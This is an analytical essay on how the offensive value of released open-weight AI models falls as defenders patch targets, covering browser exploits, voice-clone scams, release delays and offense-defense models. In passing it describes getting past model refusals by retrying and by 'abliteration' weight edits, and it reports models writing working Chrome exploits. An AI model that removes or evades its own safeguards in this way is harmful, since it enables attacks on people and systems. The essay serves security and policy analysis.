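# Which AI misuse capabilities lose value after release: targets defenders can patch and targets they cannot

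## Why a model that cannot be recalled may still become less dangerous

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to what a user types. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other companies, most of the leading ones Chinese, publish the weights. Models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify are called open-weight, and models that people can reach only through a service the developer controls are called closed. "Open-weight" is a narrower label than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it.

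*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes both the benefits and a clear drawback of publishing a model's weights. A company can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a narrow task, and count on it not to change suddenly. Some safety research is only possible with the weights. The drawback is that the developer permanently gives up control of the model.

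### What a release makes permanent

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for abuse, block certain requests, ban a customer, fix a weak safeguard or take the model down. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's disk, and whoever holds a copy can pass it on. Licence terms still apply, but developers struggle to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence banned military use but whose models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

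A downloaded model keeps some protection because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can soon get past its refusals. Testers at AISI got past occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by trying the same task a few more times. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a more thorough method called abliteration, which Anthropic's researchers used to edit the weights of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The edit weakened the model's refusals and left most of its ordinary abilities in place.

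Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the page that accompanies the download, that the model's skill at cyberattacks had grown faster than it expected during the last stage of training. The company announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This delay was its last chance to decide against the release, because it could not recall the weights afterward.

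Copies of a released model remain available, and further training can make them more capable. *GLM-5.3* has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. That training more than doubled the scores on tests of exploitation, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but the example suggests that a model's scores on release day may not be its upper limit.

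Hardware also limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs a rack of specialised processors, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. Hobbyists therefore can't run the strongest models on a desktop, but anyone can rent the hardware or buy access from a company that has it. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack on a computer network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

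### Misuse and its targets

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Misuse here means malicious use, in which somebody deliberately uses a model to do harm. A model that wipes a customer's database by mistake has malfunctioned, so this is not misuse. Scams, fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks all count as misuse. Bengio and colleagues consider the harms from AI-generated scams and fraud well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

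A released capability is something a publicly downloadable model can do that its developer can no longer withdraw. Whether it does harm depends on both the model and its target, and defenders can patch some targets but not others.

Anthropic's researchers gave a small version of GLM-5.3 the public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Google's Chrome, together with a second known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working attack. By Kumari's account, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. The attack is a danger to anyone whose browser is out of date, but it fails once a browser has installed the updates that close those flaws. Existing copies of the model can still write the same attack, but it works on fewer browsers as more people update.

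A model that can imitate a voice from a short recording can be used against people, who cannot be patched the way software can. A woman might get a call from what sounds like her son, saying he has had an accident abroad and needs money within the hour. It helps if she has read a warning, if the family has agreed on a password, or if her bank holds the transfer long enough for her to ring him back. But the attack works because a mother believes her son's voice, and she will probably be as ready to believe it in ten years as she is today.

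The attack surface of a kind of target is all the points where an attacker can reach it. A browser's attack surface includes the code that handles pages, images and scripts. For the woman on the phone, it includes her telephone, her trust in a familiar voice and her access to her savings. A patch is a change that makes a known attack fail. The term comes from software, but here it covers changes to any target, and also changes to a checkpoint, which is a step the attack must pass through and where defenders can stop it. The bank transfer is a checkpoint, so a bank that delays it has made a patch, even though the woman is as easy to deceive as before.

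Offensive value is the expected harm that a released capability adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Scammers were phoning grandparents and posing as their grandsons long before software could clone a voice, so the offensive value of voice cloning is only the extra harm it allows, for example by fooling people who would have seen through a poor impression or by letting a gang make more calls in a day.

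### Outclassed, or defended against

An open-weight model may matter less over time for two different reasons, and people who call a model "no longer dangerous" do not always say which they mean.

A model that cannot be recalled may still become less dangerous for two reasons. The first is that newer models quickly outclass it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and by November Moonshot had published the weights of an even larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who can choose freely will usually use the best tool available rather than last year's model. The second reason is that defenders have hardened the targets, as when browsers install an update.

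Suppose that 1,000 computers run a browser with a flaw, and that an old open model can write an attack that exploits it. A better open model then appears that can write the same attack in a tenth of the time, and attackers switch to it. Strictly speaking, the old model no longer has any offensive value, because it adds nothing to what attackers could do without it. But all 1,000 computers are still exposed, and perhaps in more danger, because attacks now take less time to write. Suppose instead that no new model appears and that an update fixes the flaw on 900 of the computers. The old model's attack now works on only the other 100, and so would an attack from any future model that depends on the same flaw, however capable the model is.

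People are safer only in the second case, when targets have been hardened. From here on, "decay" therefore means the loss of offensive value caused by hardened targets. To estimate it, we hold attackers' other tools fixed and assess how much defenders' changes have reduced that value. A newer model may find a new flaw in the updated browser, but that is a separate capability with its own offensive value, and it does not restore the value of the old attack.

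The release of a better model is only weak reassurance about an older open one. If the better model is closed, its developer can refuse or ban an attacker, who then goes back to the open one. If the better model is open, it may not be better at everything. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published version solved 81% of the problems on a hard cyber test, against 90.5% for a version trained without the restriction. A developer can thus publish a model that is stronger in general but deliberately weaker at attacks, so an attacker may have good reason to keep the older model.

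### How far open models trail closed ones

Most capabilities that reach the public through open weights have already existed in a closed model for some months, and that delay is how much warning defenders get.

The most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, is that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. It appears in *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of many cybersecurity tests into a single score, the Cyber ECI (for Epoch Capabilities Index), finds the open-weight model with the highest score, which was GLM-5.3, and looks up when the best closed models were at the same level. An earlier version of the index, which Epoch described in June, used about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model can construct an exploit. The index therefore mainly measures that part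 of an attacker's work, and is a weaker measure of other parts, such as moving through a company's network unnoticed.

Other groups got similar results with different tests. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. It also tested them on simulated networks. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this second result because it had fewer networks than tasks. It adds that a model may stall partway through an attack because it lacks hacking skill or because it fails to keep a long plan going, and you can't tell which from the number of steps completed. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected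 company would have. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of a closed model from four months earlier. A study by Lyptus Research, covered by The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 offensive cyber tasks.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better at cyber tasks than any earlier model. In July AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3, an open model, came out the next month. Anthropic ran it on a test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari. On that test, an open model had nearly caught up in about four months. Epoch's longer figure averages over many tests and is the better guide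 to the overall lag, but a defender responsible for a browser should probably plan for the shorter one.

The lag appears to be somewhat shorter across all abilities than in cyber alone. Epoch AI measured an average of four months in May 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. CAISI's estimate is the outlier, at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 across five domains. The newest figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose data run to 3 December 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his finding that open models have mostly been two to six months behind at release on a fixed index of general ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. Raschka did not measure cyber skills separately, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score is a poor guide to its cyber skills because of what Moonshot left out of its training.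 Epoch's 6 to 7 months remains the most recent figure for cyber.

All these estimates compare publicly available models. Closed developers often have stronger models in-house before they sell them, so the gap to the best existing model is likely larger. The longer trend is less clear than headlines about a closing gap suggest. AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk, but Epoch's estimate for general capabilities rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four the following May.

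Defenders in cybersecurity can therefore expect about half a year's notice, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". They can use this time to find and fix flaws with closed models before attackers have an open model of the same strength. That is a good deal of time for a browser maker, but it helps the woman on the phone very little, because nobody knows what to fix in her case.

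A release that no one can undo may still lead to very different amounts of harm over the years, depending on what the model's users attack. Whether a capability loses offensive value as its targets change, and how fast and how far that value falls, depends largely on how patchable the targets are. Patchability covers whether a fix exists, how complete it is, how quickly and cheaply it spreads, and whether it still works once attackers adapt.

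## What makes a target patchable

The idea that AI misuse differs by how easily people can fix its targets goes back to a conference paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), on how AI researchers were deciding whether to publish work that criminals or propagandists might use. Researchers on both sides of that debate had borrowed their concepts from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, allows time for a fix, and then tells everyone. This custom makes sense because software is easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that it would carry over to AI, because a model that imitates people can exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can fix with an update.

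### The dispute over GPT-2

The paper grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote badly by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics were reasonable, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. But it wrote more fluently than any earlier model, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version, which it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In the security profession, "responsible disclosure" means warning a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

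Larger versions followed in May, August and November, so that people could study each one before the next came out. In August OpenAI was still open to changing its plan to release the last version if people used the third maliciously.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was too cautious in releasing GPT-2. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who liked the gradual release but doubted it deserved so much fanfare. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his team's model, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish, since security researchers need access to a threat to guard against it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and put their copy online to show how easily an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan,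 pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Rowan Zellers made a fuller case for openness in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Grover generated fake news and could also detect it, and Zellers' team at the University of Washington had trained its largest version for $35,000. Zellers argued that withholding Grover would not stop a serious propagandist, who could afford to train a bigger model, and that defenders needed a realistic attack to practise against, as has long been normal in computer security. At first, though, the team gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it, and checked each applicant.

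These are good arguments if knowledge of an attack leads to a fix. Knowledge of a software flaw usually does, because the details show a programmer which lines to change. It is much less clear what anyone should have changed in response to GPT-2. OpenAI suggested that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it also had a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. OpenAI considered the detector too inaccurate to use alone, and published it while conceding that publication would help people evade it.

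OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, so the critics were probably right that this model posed little danger. But Shevlane and Dafoe were objecting to the critics' reasoning, which would have applied equally to a dangerous model.

### Why some weaknesses are easier to fix than others

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh what a publication gives attackers against what it gives defenders. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Whether defenders gain depends on factors such as whether they already knew of the danger and how many of them will work on it. It also depends on the target, and this part of the framework also applies to a capability that is already public.

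A target is patchable only if an effective solution is possible. That is more likely when the weakness is superficial, such as a programming mistake, than when it is part of how the system works. Detecting attacks may also help, provided that detection is enough to stop the attack or deter the attacker. Some attacks are so powerful that they overwhelm any defence.

A solution must then reach the targets. The owner of a website can protect every visitor at once by changing its code. Other solutions require many people to act separately. Most people will let their software update, but far fewer will replace their locks or change how they deal with one another.

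Locks are one of the paper's main examples. Offices and apartment buildings often have a master key that opens every door. Matt Blaze's *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) showed that anyone with an ordinary key to one of those doors could make the master key. The attacker files a blank key, tries it in the lock, and learns a little about the master key from whether it turns. Fewer than fifty tries and ten blanks are enough, and the lock shows no trace afterwards. Blaze knew of no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Giving them up would be a real loss to a caretaker with two hundred doors, and somebody would have to change the locks by hand in each building.

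Nuclear weapons are a more extreme example. If someone had published the engineering details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would both have become better able to destroy each other's cities but not much better at protecting their own, because there is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe also cite viruses that resist vaccination and drones that can approach an oil facility from any side.

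Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale. Physical and social systems are often much harder to change, and the paper does not rank the two. They thought AI was especially likely to exploit social systems because it automates tasks that normally require a person, such as talking on the phone. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to pose as a company's chief executive. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argued, tentatively, that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does.

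The ranking still looks right, but AI no longer belongs mainly on its social side. In 2020 language models could not write working attacks on a browser, and now open-weight models can. The paper acknowledged that the answer would vary from case to case, and it now varies so widely that a general verdict on AI misuse is of little use. Applying the framework to one kind of target at a time makes more sense.

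For example, in April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had withheld a model on grounds of danger since GPT-2. The Decoder considered the evidence for withholding Mythos stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because Mythos had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, one of the testers, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. The nine months between the first and last releases of GPT-2 produced some useful research but no comparable fixes, because GPT-2 did not give defenders a list of flaws to fix.

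### Five tests

Patchability is always relative to a particular attack on a particular kind of target. A browser may be easy to patch against one exploit and hard to patch against a fake login page that it displays perfectly correctly. Given an attack and a target, Shevlane and Dafoe's factors can serve as the basis for five tests:

1. Existence: whether there is a change to the target, or to a checkpoint in front of it, that would make the attack fail.
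2. Completeness: what share of attempts fail where the fix is in place, counting close variants of the original attack.
3. Speed of spread: how long it takes, once the fix is available, until most of the exposed targets have it.
4. Cost: the money and labour the fix takes, plus any usefulness the target loses.
5. Durability: how much of the protection is left after attackers learn of the fix and try to get around it.

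A target is highly patchable if it does well on all five tests. A good result on one test does not make up for a very bad result on another. For example, free, instant updates help little if attackers get around them within a week. "Unpatchable" here means that a target does very badly on at least one test that matters, though people may still have some defence.

A patch can exist without being widely installed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629. The gap between these numbers somewhat overstates the problem, because some reports are recent and more than 3,000 were sent without an independent check, so they may include false alarms. But the 629 counts fixes that maintainers have released, and Anthropic notes that users may not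 have installed them.

A fix for master-keyed locks existed but was not widely used. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), a reply to angry locksmiths, Blaze pointed out that several lock designs already on the market resisted his attack completely but had sold poorly. He blamed secrecy, because he had heard that the trade had known about the weakness for over fifty years without telling its customers, who therefore had no reason to pay for a better lock. This complicates Shevlane and Dafoe's use of his example, since on his account customers would have asked for the better locks if the weakness had been published. Replacing the locks already in doors would still have taken many years.

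Even software patches can be incomplete. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair programs whose flaws were not public. They examined 524 intervals in which the agents' defensive work had stopped the original exploit, and in 92 of them (about 18%) another exploit succeeded. Some intervals captured repairs still in progress, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. The result still shows that a defender can block a known attack without fixing the underlying weakness, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe had assumed that a software patch fully resolves the flaw.

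Patchability also depends on whether a fix lasts once attackers respond to it. A programmer who properly corrects a line of code closes that flaw permanently, and the attacker must look for a new one. A detector of machine-written text may not keep working, because anyone with a copy can test text against it and rewrite until the text passes. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this to a disease that evolves to escape the immune system.

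It is easy to underestimate the harm a fix does when the weakness it removes is also useful to people. For example, we recognise our relatives and colleagues by their voices, and we would have a harder time if we stopped. Shevlane and Dafoe raise the same problem with the proposal to "warn society" about machine-written text. Readers who are warned may come to distrust true reports as well as false ones, which would partly achieve what propagandists want.

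The table applies the tests to six kinds of target. Its entries are first estimates for a typical case, so nearly all of them have exceptions.

| Target | Existence | Completeness | Speed of spread | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Usually | High for the known flaw | Days to years | Low for most users | High for the known flaw |
| Fraud detection and identity checks | Usually | Partial | Weeks to months | Moderate: delays and false alarms | Low |
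| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Partial | Months to years | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| The human body | For some agents | Varies widely | Months to years | High | Varies by agent |
| Human judgement | Weak fixes only | Low | Years | High: distrust of true information | Uncertain |
| Physical infrastructure | Often, by rebuilding | Partial | Years to decades | High | Fairly high |

A bank can change its fraud filter for every customer in an afternoon once it has decided on the change, but fraudsters will soon be probing the new version. A utility may need ten years to replace vulnerable equipment, but the new equipment will probably protect it for decades. A single patchability score would hide this difference in speed and durability. Defenders whose fixes are short-lived need to keep changing them, while those whose fixes take years to deploy need to start early.

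Human judgement has a separate row from fraud because some attacks on it don't depend on a final step that defenders can block. A scam has to end in a payment, which a bank can hold, but a false news story can succeed as soon as someone believes it. A platform may label or remove the story before it reaches a reader, but no one can intervene after that.

### Which responses count as patches

Some measures that reduce the harm from a released model are not patches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures by where they act in a chain in which a developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. A developer can intervene at the first two steps, by leaving a capability out or by restricting who gets the model. The paper calls measures at the later steps adaptation, and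 they are most of what is left once the weights are public.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. It gives the example of a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient, so that he can get into an arms manufacturer's files and sell what he finds to a foreign state. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company might hide its employees' names and contact details, and the government might credibly threaten to prosecute. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company might train its staff, install a tool that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after he has got in. The company might have planted false documents among the real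 ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought.

Defence clearly counts as patching. The email goes out and the attack fails, or at least fails more often.

Remedies don't make a target patchable, because they only reduce the harm once an attack has succeeded. A hospital with backup generators suffers less when hackers shut down the grid, but the grid is no harder to shut down. Remedies can still save many lives, and they may be the best use of money when a target has no good patch.

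An avoidance measure is a patch only if it takes away something the attack needs. If the criminal cannot find out whom to write to, the attack fails, so hiding the contact details is a patch at a checkpoint. Refusing a suspicious DNA order is the same kind of patch. The threat of prison may put off most criminals, but it is not a patch, because the attack works as well as ever for anyone who is not afraid or who lives where the police cannot reach him. Bernardi and colleagues note that military strategists make the same distinction between deterrence by denial, which blocks the attack, and deterrence by punishment, which only discourages the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe's nuclear example is deterrence by punishment. Fear of retaliation may have kept India and Pakistan from using their weapons, but it has not made either country's cities any harder to destroy.

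Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much harm each success does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sorts society's protective measures into those that lower the chance of success and those that lower the harm from a success. A patch lowers the chance of success, punishment mainly lowers the number of attempts, and remedies lower the harm from each success. All three reduce the offensive value of a released capability, but only the reduction from patches counts as decay. The distinction matters because the protection from punishment and remedies is soon lost if a government stops prosecuting or a hospital stops maintaining its generators. A corrected program stays corrected without upkeep, although filters and screening systems do need it.

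### Two neighbouring ideas

Writers on this subject more often use the term "offense-defense balance", which comes from international relations and refers to the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that people also use it to mean the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the extent of the damage, and plain difficulty or inconvenience. The paper questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal in either case is to push it further towards defence.

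In all of these senses, the balance compares attackers and defenders at a given moment or level of effort, while patchability concerns what defenders can change once they know of an attack. Attackers can therefore have the advantage even when each flaw they exploit is easy to patch. This may well be true of software currently, since an attacker needs only one open flaw and AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Several maintainers of open-source software have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they cannot keep up. A large dam, by contrast, is very hard to damage, so the balance favours the defender, but if somebody found a practical way to breach it, the owners might need years to rebuild.

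Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that some uses of AI may favour the attacker even when defenders have the better model. Their example is a model that predicts how proteins behave. A very capable one might still not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such a case, the attacker has the advantage because no fix exists.

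Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt to AI. A resilient society notices new risks, works out possible responses, puts them in place and checks whether they work. Patchability is a property of the target instead. A rich and well-run country still cannot protect its cities from a nuclear bomb, and a badly run office may leave a free security update uninstalled for years. Resilience does affect how quickly fixes spread, and in the long run it may affect whether anyone finds them. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of airbags, which somebody had to invent before they could protect people in car crashes.

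AI developers have begun to count on this kind of adaptation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes "societal readiness" among its protections against misuse. This means using AI to harden society's defences, for instance by rapidly patching critical infrastructure, so that people with access to a dangerous model still could not do severe harm with it. That aim is plausible for flaws in the software that runs a power station, but much less plausible for the station's electrical transformers or for what voters believe. There is little evidence so far on how well such measures work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

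## A simple model of how offensive value falls

Two of the five tests, speed of spread and durability, largely determine how the offensive value of a released capability changes over the years. A short equation illustrates how they combine. Its rates are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them on a real target.

### The equation

Take again 1,000 computers with a flaw that a released model can exploit. Let s(t) be the share of them still open to the attack t months after the release, so that s(0) = 1. Owners fix the open computers at a rate k. Meanwhile fixed computers become vulnerable again at a rate r, because somebody restores an old version from a backup or buys a replacement with the same flaw. Fixing takes ks away from the open share each month and reopening adds r(1 − s), so

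ds/dt = r(1 − s) − ks

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at s = r/(r + k). On the way there, it follows the curve

s(t) = r/(r + k) + [k/(r + k)] e^(−(r + k)t)

The capability's offensive value in any month is its uplift times the harm per success times s(t). Uplift is the number of extra successful attacks the capability would allow each month if every target were open. If uplift is 20 and each success costs the victim $10,000, the capability does $200,000 of harm a month at first, and less as s(t) falls. Uplift and harm per success stay constant because decay here means only the value lost as targets are hardened.

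### Speed, final level and total harm

In the quick case below, k is 0.5 a month and r is 0.05, so an open computer waits two months for its fix on average. In the slow case, k is 0.01 and r is 0.001, so the average wait is 100 months, which is more like heavy equipment that owners replace when it wears out. In the last case there is no fix, so k is zero.

| Case | Open after six months | Open after five years | Final level | Harm over five years, in months of full exposure |
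|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 12% | 9% | 9% | 7.1 |
| Slow | 94% | 56% | 9% | 45.4 |
| No fix | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 |

Both the quick and slow cases settle at 91% fixed, because the final level depends only on the ratio of the two rates and r is a tenth of k in both. The speed depends on the sum of the rates, so the distance to the final level halves every 1.3 months in the quick case and every 63 months in the slow case. Although both targets end up equally safe, the slow one is much less safe for decades.

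Total harm is proportional to the area under s(t). The last column gives this area in months of full exposure, meaning the equivalent number of months with every target open. If each month of full exposure causes $200,000 in harm, the five-year total is about $1.4 million in the quick case, $9.1 million in the slow case and $12 million if there is no fix.

Defenders' priorities also differ between the two cases. In the quick case, about 5.5 of the 7.1 months come from the 9% of computers that are open at any time, and the rest come from the first rush of attacks. Doubling k would cut the total to 3.8 months, but stopping all reopening would cut it to 2. In the slow case, doubling k would cut the total from 45 months to 35, while stopping all reopening would barely change it. Defenders of software should therefore pay close attention to machines that reopen, and defenders of slow targets should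 mostly try to go faster.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a similar result for defenders who repeatedly test an AI system and repair its weaknesses to malicious prompts. Defenders will eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each open one, and repairs last. However, this can take a long time. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance per round of finding each open one, their formula guarantees a 99% chance of full coverage after 231 rounds of testing. If the chance of finding each open attack is 0.1% per round, the same guarantee requires 11,513 rounds.

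The result is weaker if new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the system starts accepting longer documents. Defenders still block each attack eventually, but at any moment another may be open. The finite case is like r = 0 in the equation, and the growing case is roughly like r > 0.

### What a delay gains

Suppose a developer holds a model back for six months, about as long as open models trail closed ones at cyberattacks, and owners start fixing their computers as soon as the delay begins. By release day, the model's offensive value has already been falling for six months. The next table again gives harm in months of full exposure, counted from release.

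| Case | Open on release day | Harm in the next six months | Harm in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, no delay | 100% | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Quick, six months' delay | 12% | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Slow, no delay | 100% | 5.8 | 45.4 |
| Slow, six months' delay | 94% | 5.5 | 42.8 |
| No fix, with or without delay | 100% | 6.0 | 60 |

In the quick case, the delay prevents over 70% of the harm in the first six months. Another six months would add little, since the open share would fall only from 12% to 9%. In the slow case, the delay prevents about 6% of the harm, and the developer would have to wait 25 years for the open share to fall to 12%.

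A delay still helps with slow targets. Over five years it prevents about 2.5 months of full exposure in the slow case, compared with 1.6 in the quick one, because a slow target that somebody fixes early would otherwise have stayed open for years. But for slow targets this reduction is small compared with the harm that remains. The delay also postpones the harm by six months, even where there is no fix, and some people will think that worthwhile.

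Beyond postponing attacks, delaying a model's release helps only if defenders fix flaws during the delay. If owners first learn of a flaw when the model comes out, every computer with that flaw is still vulnerable on release day. Mozilla, for example, used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix flaws in Firefox.

Attackers must also lack an equally good model in the meantime. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that a group of defenders with early access deploys its protection before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the head start lasts for a time τ, the chance is

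μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed no more than one time in nine. With the baseline values that Commey assumes for illustration, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, and the same one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. The formula leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the defenders, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

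The length of a delay may also affect how fast people work. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, examined how long a software maker should have to fix a flaw before the public learns of it, and noted that this period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to finish but not enough to put the work off. In the equation, k therefore depends partly on the delay, and an AI developer who announces a firm release date may get more flaws fixed than one who waits indefinitely.

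*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to the release of AI models. In its calculation, a developer chooses how long defenders have exclusive access to a new model, and each extra week has a downside for the developer. With two flaws to fix and Mythos Preview as the new model, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is typically 12 weeks.

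These week counts deserve little trust because they depend on an assumed penalty for delay and on estimates of each AI model's skill from five "experts" that were all GPT-5.1 playing different roles. When Landolt and colleagues varied the skill estimates, the more general result that some head start is better than immediate release held in 80% to 95% of runs.

### When both sides improve

The equation holds attackers' tools fixed, but a newly released AI model usually helps both attackers and defenders. Several published models suggest that equal help generally doesn't cancel out.

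Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides put more into a conflict. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which in their model are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Let a system have N flaws, and let the attacker find A of them and the defender D, each at random. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then

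A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine zero-days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the attacker has nine again, and at 100 each it has none. More effort on both sides therefore favours the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and favours the defender after that.

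Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army cannot guard a whole border, so the invader masses troops at a thinly held point. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to guard all of it.

The pattern appears under four conditions. First, fully protecting a point must stop attacks there. Second, the defender must be able to fully protect every point. Third, before the defender does so, the attacker must be able to reach some poorly protected points. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would collide with one another if a ship fired enough to block every path. More missiles on both sides would then mean more hits.

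If a target has no fix, defenders cannot fully protect a point, so there is no reason to expect the balance to shift in their favour later. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future work phishing and pathogens, two of the cases where this shift is most doubtful.

Their software example also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, which sets r to zero. In practice, defenders would have to find most flaws faster than programmers write new ones. On the other hand, the example assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both search with the same released model, they may well find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

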